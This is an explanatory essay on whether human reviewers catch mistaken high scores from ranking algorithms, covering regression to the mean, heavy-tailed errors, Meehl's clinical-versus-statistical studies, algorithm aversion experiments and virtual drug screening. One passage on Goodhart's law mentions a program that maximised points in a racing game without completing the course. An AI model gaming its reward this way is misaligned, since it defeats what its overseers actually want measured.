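# Whether human experts catch mistaken high scores given by algorithms

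## How an algorithm comes to give a mistaken high score, and what a second look can add

Many organisations use an algorithm to rank cases and then have a trained person review the ones near the top. Drug companies have chemists inspect the molecules that a program rates most promising, and some child-protection offices have staff review the calls with the highest risk scores. The algorithm works from observable criteria, which are the recorded features of a case, such as a test result or the number of earlier arrests. It uses them to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as whether a child will come to harm. These features can be misleading, so some cases get a spurious high score, meaning one they do not deserve on the quality or risk the algorithm is meant to measure. It is an empirical question whether expert reviewers catch these cases, accept them, or reject sound and spurious scores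 alike because they distrust the algorithm.

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, for example, scores universities with a weighted formula, and in 2021 Columbia University came joint second. Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind the score. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* reports that the university had told the magazine that 96.5% of its non-medical faculty worked full time, while data it had reported to the US Department of Education pointed to about 74.1%. Columbia later admitted errors in two other inputs that Thaddeus had questioned, class size and the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field. These carry 8% and 3% of the weight in the formula, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*. With corrected data, Columbia fell to 18th place, Pesquisa FAPESP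 reported. The formula could not catch the mistake because it only added up the numbers it received, but Thaddeus could compare them with a second set of figures.

### Four sources of a spurious high score

Columbia's problem was wrong input data, which can also arise without anyone misreporting anything. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe a risk tool for child-protection calls. For a time, its database queries returned zeros instead of real values, so staff saw misestimated scores. They say that such glitches are common and that organisations rarely disclose them.

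A score can be wrong even when every input is correct, because the formula may leave out a decisive fact. In the standard example, from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but the table will still give 90%. A broken-leg case is one where a single rare, decisive fact outside the formula makes its prediction wrong. Someone who knows about the leg has private information, meaning facts about a case that the expert has and the algorithm does not.

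Sometimes people shape a case to meet an algorithm's criteria. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of citation counts, which are used as a proxy for the much vaguer quality of being a good scientist, but which a scientist can pursue for their own sake. A measure can also fail without any person trying to game it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a program that learned to play a racing video game by maximising its points and reached a high score without completing the course.

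The remaining source of mistaken high scores is chance. Every score contains some random error, upward for some cases and downward for others. These errors cancel out over all cases but not among the highest-scoring ones, because an upward error makes a case more likely to score high.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose each case has a true quality, which is normally distributed across cases with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm's score equals true quality plus an error, which is also normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of quality. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

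If an algorithm ranks 1,000 cases, the top score will be about 4.6 on average. This is because the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.41. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to any particular score. About 2.3 of the 4.6 points are therefore true quality and 2.3 are error. The average error in the top score grows with the number of cases. The best of ten would score only about 2.2, of which 1.1 is error.

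A case with a true quality of 2.3 is still better than almost 99% of the field. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate can be the right decision, and that the mistake is believing the estimate. But 2.3 is only the average true quality of cases that score 4.6. Their true quality has a variance of 1/2, or a standard deviation of about 0.7. If a case needs a quality of at least 2 to deserve its place, roughly one in three cases with that score will fall short, and these are the ones a reviewer would have to find.

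Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it the name that decision analysts use. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on AI systems that test revisions of themselves and keep the best-scoring one, gives a general formula. When the test data are fresh, the top score overstates true quality by (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group usually exceeds the mean. In the example above, this gives 1/2 × 1.41 × 3.24, which is again 2.3.

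A cut-off produces the same bias even when cases aren't compared with each other. If a change actually makes things worse by 1 point, and the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the average error is 1.53 points, according to the same paper.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the cases' true values are. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, each estimated with a normal error of standard deviation 1. When all three have the same true value, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. For options with different true values, the figures first published were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. With true values spaced 1 apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the original 0.22, and the best option is chosen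 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, the overestimate falls to 0.07. Mistaken high scores are therefore mainly a problem when real differences are small compared with the error, or when there are a great many cases to choose from.

### When errors have heavy tails

All of this assumed normally distributed errors, under which very large mistakes almost never occur. Many real quantities have heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. If a further error, such as a misplaced decimal, added 10 points to the scores of ten of the same 1,000 cases, regardless of their quality, those ten would almost always take the top ten places. Their true quality would average 0, the same as that of ten cases picked at random.

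Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the selection threshold keeps rising, the average true quality of the cases above it falls back to the average of the whole population. This happens because a very high score can come from either a good case with a moderate error or an ordinary case with an enormous one, and the second is more likely when errors are heavy-tailed. If errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps selecting better cases.

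El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how score and quality correlate among the top-ranked cases. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law (a common type of heavy tail) and their tail is thicker than that of quality, the correlation can become negative, so that among the top cases a higher score indicates a worse case. They also derive a rough limit on how selective one should be, which applies only if errors are thick-tailed in this way. Even if score and quality correlate at 0.99 over all cases, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few scoring systems in use come anywhere near that.

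Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two reward models, programs that grade a chatbot's answers during its training, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They caution that this may not hold for later systems, or for errors that depend on quality. That dependence can matter as much as the tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case where low-quality items tend to have the largest errors, so the worst items get the highest scores. Something similar could happen wherever people with the weakest cases have the most reason to make them look strong.

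### What a second reading adds

The case that scored 4.6 has an expected true quality of 2.3, with a remaining variance of 1/2. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the algorithm now reads the case afresh, making an error that also has variance 1 but is independent of the algorithm's. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, adds up across independent sources of information. What we knew about cases in general, the score, and the review each contribute 1, so the review raises total precision from 2 to 3 and reduces the remaining variance from 1/2 to 1/3.

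The best estimate of quality is then the sum of the two readings divided by three. If the reviewer's own reading is 0, the estimate falls from 2.3 to about 1.5. It stays above 0 because the reviewer is as fallible as the algorithm, so ignoring the algorithm's score would discard half of the evidence.

A second reading helps only to the extent that the reviewer's errors are independent of the algorithm's. If the reviewer repeats the algorithm's error, the variance stays at 1/2, however careful the reading. If the two errors correlate at 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.43, less than half the reduction an independent reading would give. People can easily come to share an algorithm's errors by working from the same incomplete file or by seeing the score before they form a view.

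A second algorithm may repeat the first one's mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the common practice of using statistical models both to choose decisions and to estimate how much good they will do. Of 55 papers they found in *Management Science*, all but two relied on it. They simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard method gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%. One popular safeguard is to split the data and train a separate model on each half, one for choosing and one for evaluating. Using separate data removes chance error, but they constructed examples where the safeguard still fails because the form of both models oversimplifies the world in the same way.

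A second look helps most with gross errors. In the ten cases with the misplaced decimal, the reviewer's rough reading would average about 0, ten points below the score, and a gap that large is easy to notice. A broken leg is just as obvious. Private information like this is the strongest reason to expect that an expert can improve on a ranking, and it was already central to a dispute in psychology seventy years ago.

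### Meehl and the record of expert judgment

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method, a trained person weighs the facts mentally, while the statistical method combines them by a fixed rule, usually based on past outcomes for similar people. Meehl considered only forecasts with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or whether an applicant would do well at law school.

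About 20 studies had made the comparison by then. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. In one of these studies, by Sarbin in 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using aptitude scores, school records, further tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only the aptitude score and the school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

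Later, larger reviews confirmed the pattern. Grove and Meehl report a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. The researchers counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, for example 60% correct against 50%. The formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. The 8 studies had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found the statistical method about 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group of comparisons. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports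 that 52% of the 48 comparisons in that group favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favoured the clinicians.

Recht argues that the result is close to a mathematical necessity. If people are grouped by identical recorded features, a forecaster who has only those features must give everyone in a group the same forecast, p. If a fraction q of the group has the outcome, and the penalty for each forecast is its squared distance from what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's rate. A good table of past cases approximates that rate, and an expert with the same facts can at best match it.

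By this argument, experts can improve on the algorithm only by using facts that are not on record. Yet in most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they still seldom outperformed it. Either the extra facts rarely mattered or the clinicians used them badly, and comparing averages cannot show which.

Meehl granted that clinicians could spot a broken leg, but he thought the danger was that they would see too many. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts and is right in 90 cases out of 100. An expert reviews all 100 and reverses 20, including all 10 of the formula's mistakes. The expert has also spoiled 10 correct forecasts, so 90 are still correct. If the 20 reversals catch only 5 of the mistakes, the number correct drops to 80. Reversals improve accuracy only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases reversed. Meehl's remedy,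 as Recht recounts it, was to record how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different, and to ignore them if the table still does better.

That arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* attributes much of the difference between doctors and formulas in diagnosis to the threshold each uses for calling a patient ill. A doctor who reverses many negative results may be wrong most of the time and still do good, if missing a disease is far worse than doing an unnecessary test.

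### The expert as reviewer of a formula

Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. In current practice, the expert usually judges the case after seeing the score. Grove and Meehl rejected the idea that the two methods simply complement each other. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee expects failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so somebody has to decide which prediction to follow.

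But an expert who is less accurate than the algorithm can still be useful as a reviewer. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the reviewer's error has a variance of 2, twice the algorithm's. The reviewer working alone would leave a variance of 0.67 in true quality, compared with 0.5 for the algorithm. Combining the two readings properly would reduce it to 0.4. To achieve this, the reviewer would have to give the score twice the weight of the personal reading, and the reviewer's errors would have to be independent of the algorithm's. The meta-analyses compared experts alone with algorithms alone, so they do not show whether reviewers in practice get close to 0.4. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the practical case for having such a reviewer. The child-protection tool they studied computes its score from administrative records, while the worker also hears what the caller says.

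An override is a decision by a person with authority that departs from what the score or rule recommends. It is a corrective override if the score is wrong in that case. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, or abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still does better than people. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

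De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task helps predict which of these two biases will dominate. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a true answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best method is often wrong and the user sees it fail. On that view, a radiologist is more likely to accept a false alarm, and a judge is more likely to discard a sound score.

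## How to tell expert correction from distrust of machines

How often a reviewer overrides an algorithm does not, on its own, show whether the reviewer is correcting it. Suppose an algorithm passes on its 1,000 top-ranked cases, of which 800 are sound (they deserve their high scores) and 200 are spurious (they do not). Reviewer A rejects 60% of the spurious cases and 10% of the sound ones, which removes 120 spurious and 80 sound cases. Of the 800 that remain, 720 are sound, so the share of sound cases rises from 80% to 90%. Reviewer B rejects 25% of both kinds, which removes 50 spurious and 200 sound cases. Of the 750 that remain, 600 are sound, so the share is still 80%.

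Reviewer A overrode 20% of the scores and reviewer B overrode 25%, so a manager who saw only these rates would think the two much alike. They differ in selectivity, which is the rate at which a reviewer rejects spurious high scores divided by the rate at which they reject sound ones. A rejected 60% of the spurious scores and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a selectivity of 6. B's selectivity is 1, which would be expected from overriding scores at random.

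Overrides may not improve accuracy even when a reviewer's selectivity is above 1. The list has four sound cases for every spurious one, so selectivity must be above 4 for most overrides to be corrective, which is Meehl's condition for reversals to improve accuracy. A meets this condition, with 120 corrective overrides and 80 mistakes, a net gain of 40. If keeping a spurious case does twice as much harm as losing a sound one, a selectivity above 2 is enough for overrides to reduce total harm. The share of corrective overrides also depends heavily on how many scores are spurious. If only 20 of the 1,000 were spurious and A rejected spurious and sound cases at the same rates as before, A would reject 12 spurious cases and 98 sound ones, so about nine in ten overrides would be wrong.

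### Ability to discriminate and readiness to reject

In signal detection theory, a reviewer's performance depends on how well they can tell spurious cases from sound ones and how suspicious they must be to reject a case. The reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each case, and rejects those for which it exceeds a personal threshold. Spurious cases raise more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion of the two kinds, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of spurious cases rejected, F is the share of sound cases rejected, and z converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. This gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53, for A and 0 for B.

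Distrust of machines lowers a reviewer's threshold for rejection but doesn't change how well the reviewer tells sound cases from spurious ones. If A became more distrustful and rejected 30% of the sound cases, then at the same d′ A would reject about 84% of the spurious ones. The remaining list would be about 95% sound, but A would have lost 240 good cases instead of 80, and A's selectivity would have fallen from 6 to 2.8. A fair comparison between reviewers therefore needs both rejection rates, since a change in threshold alone can change either a ratio or a total.

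*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people reject wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Among participants who had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

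A lower threshold would produce that pattern without any difference in skill, and the task rewarded a low threshold because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. On a list where only one score in five is wrong, the same scepticism could easily reduce accuracy. A little extra work was enough to raise the threshold. When participants had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their ability to tell wrong suggestions from correct ones depended on the type of mistake. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing slips, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules.

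### Comparing overrides with the truth

The most direct test is whether experts override wrong scores more often than correct ones. This requires knowing which scores were wrong, independently of the reviewer's judgment. Beck and colleagues knew because they had planted the errors, and the faulty child-protection tool described earlier allowed the same test with errors that occurred naturally. Reviewers can do worse than random. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

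When the score is a probability, a single outcome cannot show that it was wrong. If 1,000 people each have an 80% chance of repaying a loan, about 200 will default even though every score was right, and no reviewer could have identified them in advance. Researchers therefore have to look at groups. If reviewers had good reason to override many scores of 80%, the people whose scores they overrode should repay clearly less than 80% of the time.

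A reviewer will also catch some mistakes by luck, so it is useful to compare their overrides with the same number made at random. Overriding 200 of the 1,000 cases at random would catch about 40 spurious ones, with a standard deviation of about 5. A found 120. B's 250 overrides included 50 spurious cases, which is the average for 250 random overrides. The comparison is not very informative when there are few overrides. Twenty random overrides would catch four spurious cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a reviewer who caught six may have been lucky.

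A reviewer can also beat a lottery without having private information. If errors are normally distributed, as in the earlier example, the lowest-scoring cases on a list are more likely to be spurious than the highest-scoring ones. A reviewer who always rejected the bottom 200 would therefore do better than chance, but the organisation could get the same benefit by raising its cut-off. A stricter test compares the reviewer's overrides with random overrides of cases that have the same scores and similar recorded features. A reviewer who still does better must be using information that is not on record.

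### Outcomes that nobody sees

These comparisons require outcomes for the rejected cases, which often do not exist. An employer, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 200 of 1,000 job applicants, and the employer later finds that 90% of the 800 people hired do well. The reviewer may have improved a list on which 80% were suitable, in which case 60% of the rejected applicants were unsuitable. Or 90% may have been suitable from the start and the reviewer rejected 200 at random, in which case only 10% of the rejected applicants were unsuitable. The employer's records would be the same in both cases because they only show how the people hired performed.

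An interviewer may turn someone down because of a fact outside the file. When this happens, hired people with similar files are a poor guide to how that person would have done. A comparison that assumes rejected applicants would have done as well as hired ones with the same recorded features rules out such private information, so it will make the algorithm look better than it is and the interviewer worse.

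The surest solution is to let through a random sample of cases regardless of the reviewer's decision, and to follow up every case in the sample. This is cheap when the cases are molecules to be tested, but hard to defend when they are defendants whom a judge considers dangerous. Studies of bail have instead used differences in strictness between judges.

### Overrides that serve another aim

Even complete outcome data can mislead if the decision-maker was pursuing a goal that the score does not measure. Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges in Virginia, who were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still regard youth as a reason for a shorter sentence. An analyst who checked only reoffending would count this leniency as a bad prediction, and one who checked only agreement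 with the score might count it as algorithm aversion. Both could be mistaken. The judge is not correcting the score, which may be accurate, but the leniency does not show that the judge distrusts the algorithm.

The same difficulty is greater in university admissions. Lee and colleagues point out that officers choose a class that has to meet several competing goals, so there is no single correct decision to check a score against. Researchers can still study whether the score influences the decision, but they can't tell how many of the officers' departures from it are errors.

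### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Experimenters can study distrust separately by giving participants no information beyond what the algorithm uses. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) did this in five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast the class percentile that real business-school students had reached. Participants saw the same eight facts about each student that a statistical model used, such as test scores and interview quality.

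Some participants first practiced on 15 cases, then saw how accurate their own forecasts, the model's, or both had been. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next 10 students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

In this task the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same effect appeared in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, where the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the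 whole explanation.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts in the practice stage, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those 610 people's counterparts who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Watching the model reduced people's confidence in it in every study, but watching a human make larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one. High expectations may have contributed to the loss of confidence in the model. In one airline study, members of the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

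This is strong evidence of algorithm aversion, because participants gave up money to avoid a forecaster that most of them had seen do better. However, they made one choice for all ten students before seeing any of them, so they couldn't accept some forecasts and reject others. The studies show that visible errors can make people abandon an algorithm, but not how a professional handles one suspicious score. Reviewers of top-ranked cases may be especially prone to this aversion, because overestimates are concentrated at the top of a ranking and these reviewers therefore see a worse record than the algorithm has overall.

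### Letting people adjust the algorithm

A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Others could choose the model and still adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20. The researchers repeated the study with other samples and with the airline task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on forecasts of bicycle rentals.

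| Task and total sample | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could make limited changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75–77% |
| Test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bicycle rentals, 280 people online (Bohlen and colleagues) | 51% | 74% |

How much people were allowed to adjust the model's estimates hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In the online study of test scores, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its estimates by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when the limit was 2. Explaining the model did much less to persuade people to use it than letting them adjust it. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants charts of how the model worked, and 64% of them chose it, compared with 60% of those who saw no charts, a difference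 that could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts generally became more accurate when people could change them, but mainly because more people used the model. The changes were often poor. In the airline study, people who could replace 10 of the model's forecasts did no better than those who had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all. In the laboratory study, people who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts replaced 8.5 on average, or more than 40% of the total, though they had no information about the students that the model lacked.

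Bohlen and colleagues warn against treating every departure from a model as aversion. In their study, 67 of the 68 participants who did better than the model had access to its predictions. The researchers infer that some users had found and corrected the model's shortcomings. Their warning is fair, but these numbers are weak evidence of skill. About 165 participants could see the predictions and change them. If all of them had made small changes at random, nearly half would have finished slightly ahead of the model by luck. People who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model.

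### The same advice under two labels

A person who ignores an algorithm may distrust machines or may dislike taking any advice. One way to tell is to give everyone the same advice and change only its label. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of other people. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

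The researchers measured weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and moves to 153 has a weight of 50%. The average was 45% when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labelled as coming from humans. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when they forecast song rankings (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and these researchers expected the opposite.

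This is compatible with the business-school experiments, though it seems to contradict them. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm perform, and people without that experience in the earlier studies had also either preferred the model or been indifferent. Lay people seem to start with some trust in algorithms and lose it when they see errors. People's regard for their own judgment also matters. In another of the 2019 experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

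Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 lay people and 70 professionals who worked in American national security. The tasks were the photograph and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice under either label. With the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's.

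The loss of accuracy rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, so we can infer little from the size of the loss. The reaction to the labels is more informative. If the researchers had tested only the algorithm label, they might have concluded that the professionals distrusted machines. The results with the second label suggest that the professionals relied on their own judgment whoever was advising them. Low use of an algorithm by experts is therefore not enough to establish algorithm aversion. The label test also can't show whether an expert was right to reject a particular piece of advice, because it measures how experts react to the source, not whether they can spot bad advice.

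### Changing the score at random

The results of experiments with invented advice may not apply to real decisions, but knowingly giving some real applicants a misleading score would be unethical. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems at a highly selective American university by building two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. The models used the same method and were about equally accurate, but one was trained on two years of past applications and the other on only one. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

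The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%, and the draw determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one. If officers simply followed the score, applicants shown with their higher score should have been admitted clearly more often. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with no effect. Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

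The researchers conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of applicants with two different scores were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point would raise a typical applicant's chances by a quarter. Officers are therefore unlikely to have relied heavily on the score, but it may have influenced them moderately.

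It also does not show whether the officers were good at spotting mistakes. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have paid the score little attention, or may have used it but ignored small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus their attention, and did not accept or reject any applicant on the score alone. The models had also learned to imitate past admission decisions, so their scores may have added little to what experienced officers could already see in the file.

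Reviewers who ignore a score entirely throw away evidence. In the earlier example, where the reviewer and the algorithm are equally accurate, a score one point higher should raise the reviewer's estimate by a third of a point. Randomly varying the scores shows how much weight reviewers give them, but judging whether that weight is right also requires knowing how accurate the scores are.

### People and algorithms combined

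Many experiments have measured whether people do better with an algorithm than without one, without examining people's motives. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 of these experiments. It distinguished augmentation, where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, where the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone. It expressed results as g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

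On average, they found augmentation but no synergy. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In October 2026 the same group published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), that also covers newer generative AI. It reports a gain of 0.53 over people alone, based on 1,955 comparisons, and a shortfall of −0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone, based on the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict the effect in any one workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI systems, notes that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

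People who override an AI selectively can still do worse than the AI alone, so the shortfall doesn't prove that people override AI blindly. In one of the pooled experiments, on detecting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, according to Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. If, out of 100 reviews, people reversed 8 of the AI's 27 wrong answers and 12 of its 73 correct ones, they would get 69 right. They would have reversed 30% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones, and the ratio of these rates, their selectivity, would be about 1.8. They would have some ability to tell good answers from bad, but they would need a selectivity above 2.7 to improve on the AI.

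The same arithmetic helps explain why, in the meta-analysis, combining people with AI tended to give better results than either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better. If an algorithm is right in 60% of cases, a reviewer needs a selectivity above only 1.5 to improve on it. If it is right in 95% of cases, the reviewer needs a selectivity above 19. A reviewer can therefore improve a weak algorithm's results but make a strong algorithm's results worse with the same selectivity.

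## Chemists inspecting the top molecules of a virtual screen

Drug discovery allows an unusually direct test of expert review, because a laboratory can make a molecule and measure whether it works. Most drugs act by attaching to a protein in the body, often in a pocket on its surface. In a virtual screen, a docking program estimates how well each molecule in a large library would fit the pocket and ranks the molecules by that estimate. Chemists then inspect the top-ranked molecules and choose a few dozen or a few hundred to make and test.

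### How docking works

In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2019) docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein through which brain cells respond to dopamine. Almost none of these molecules had ever existed, but a supplier could make most of them to order by joining stock ingredients using one of 130 well-tested reactions.

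The program started from a three-dimensional model of the receptor's pocket. It tried each molecule there in about 3,300 orientations and, because molecules can twist around their bonds, in an average of 479 shapes. For every arrangement, it estimated an energy from how closely the molecule fit, the attraction between electric charges, and the energy needed to strip away the water around the molecule. The best energy became the molecule's score. The team then grouped similar molecules, kept the best-scoring one from each group, and removed any that resembled compounds already known to bind to this family of receptors.

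Calculating each molecule's score took about one second of computing time. *Virtual Screening in Search for a Chemical Probe for Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme 2* explains that a program cannot take much longer than this and still screen a billion molecules on an ordinary computer cluster, but that a second is too short to calculate binding accurately.

The scores are still informative. Lyu and colleagues tested 549 molecules from all parts of the ranking, counting a molecule as a hit if it displaced more than half of a radioactive compound from the receptor at a fixed concentration. Among the best-scoring molecules, 22% to 26% were hits, so about three in four had mistakenly high scores. The hit rate fell to 12% further down the ranking and to zero among the worst-scoring molecules tested.

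### Why false hits crowd the top of a large library

Chemists could choose from about 3.5 million readily available molecules in 2016, and from more than 29 billion by 2023. To see how this growth affects rankings, three members of the D4 team docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They then drew 30 random subsets of each size they tested, starting at 100,000 molecules. The scores of the best 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in library size, and showed no sign of levelling off.

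The scores of the very best molecules improved faster than that. When the researchers inspected these molecules, they found scoring errors rather than exceptionally good fits. Against the D4 receptor, the program had bent molecules into shapes that require far more energy than it had counted. Against the sigma-2 receptor, it had underestimated the energy needed to remove water from some molecules and had put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places on others. More than 98% of the top 100 molecules out of 1.3 billion had misplaced hydrogens.

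Researchers call these molecules artifacts or "cheaters". Like the misplaced decimals in the earlier example, the errors in their scores are rare but very large. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact and artifacts outrank everything else. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 artifacts, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 molecules would waste 10 tests with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one.

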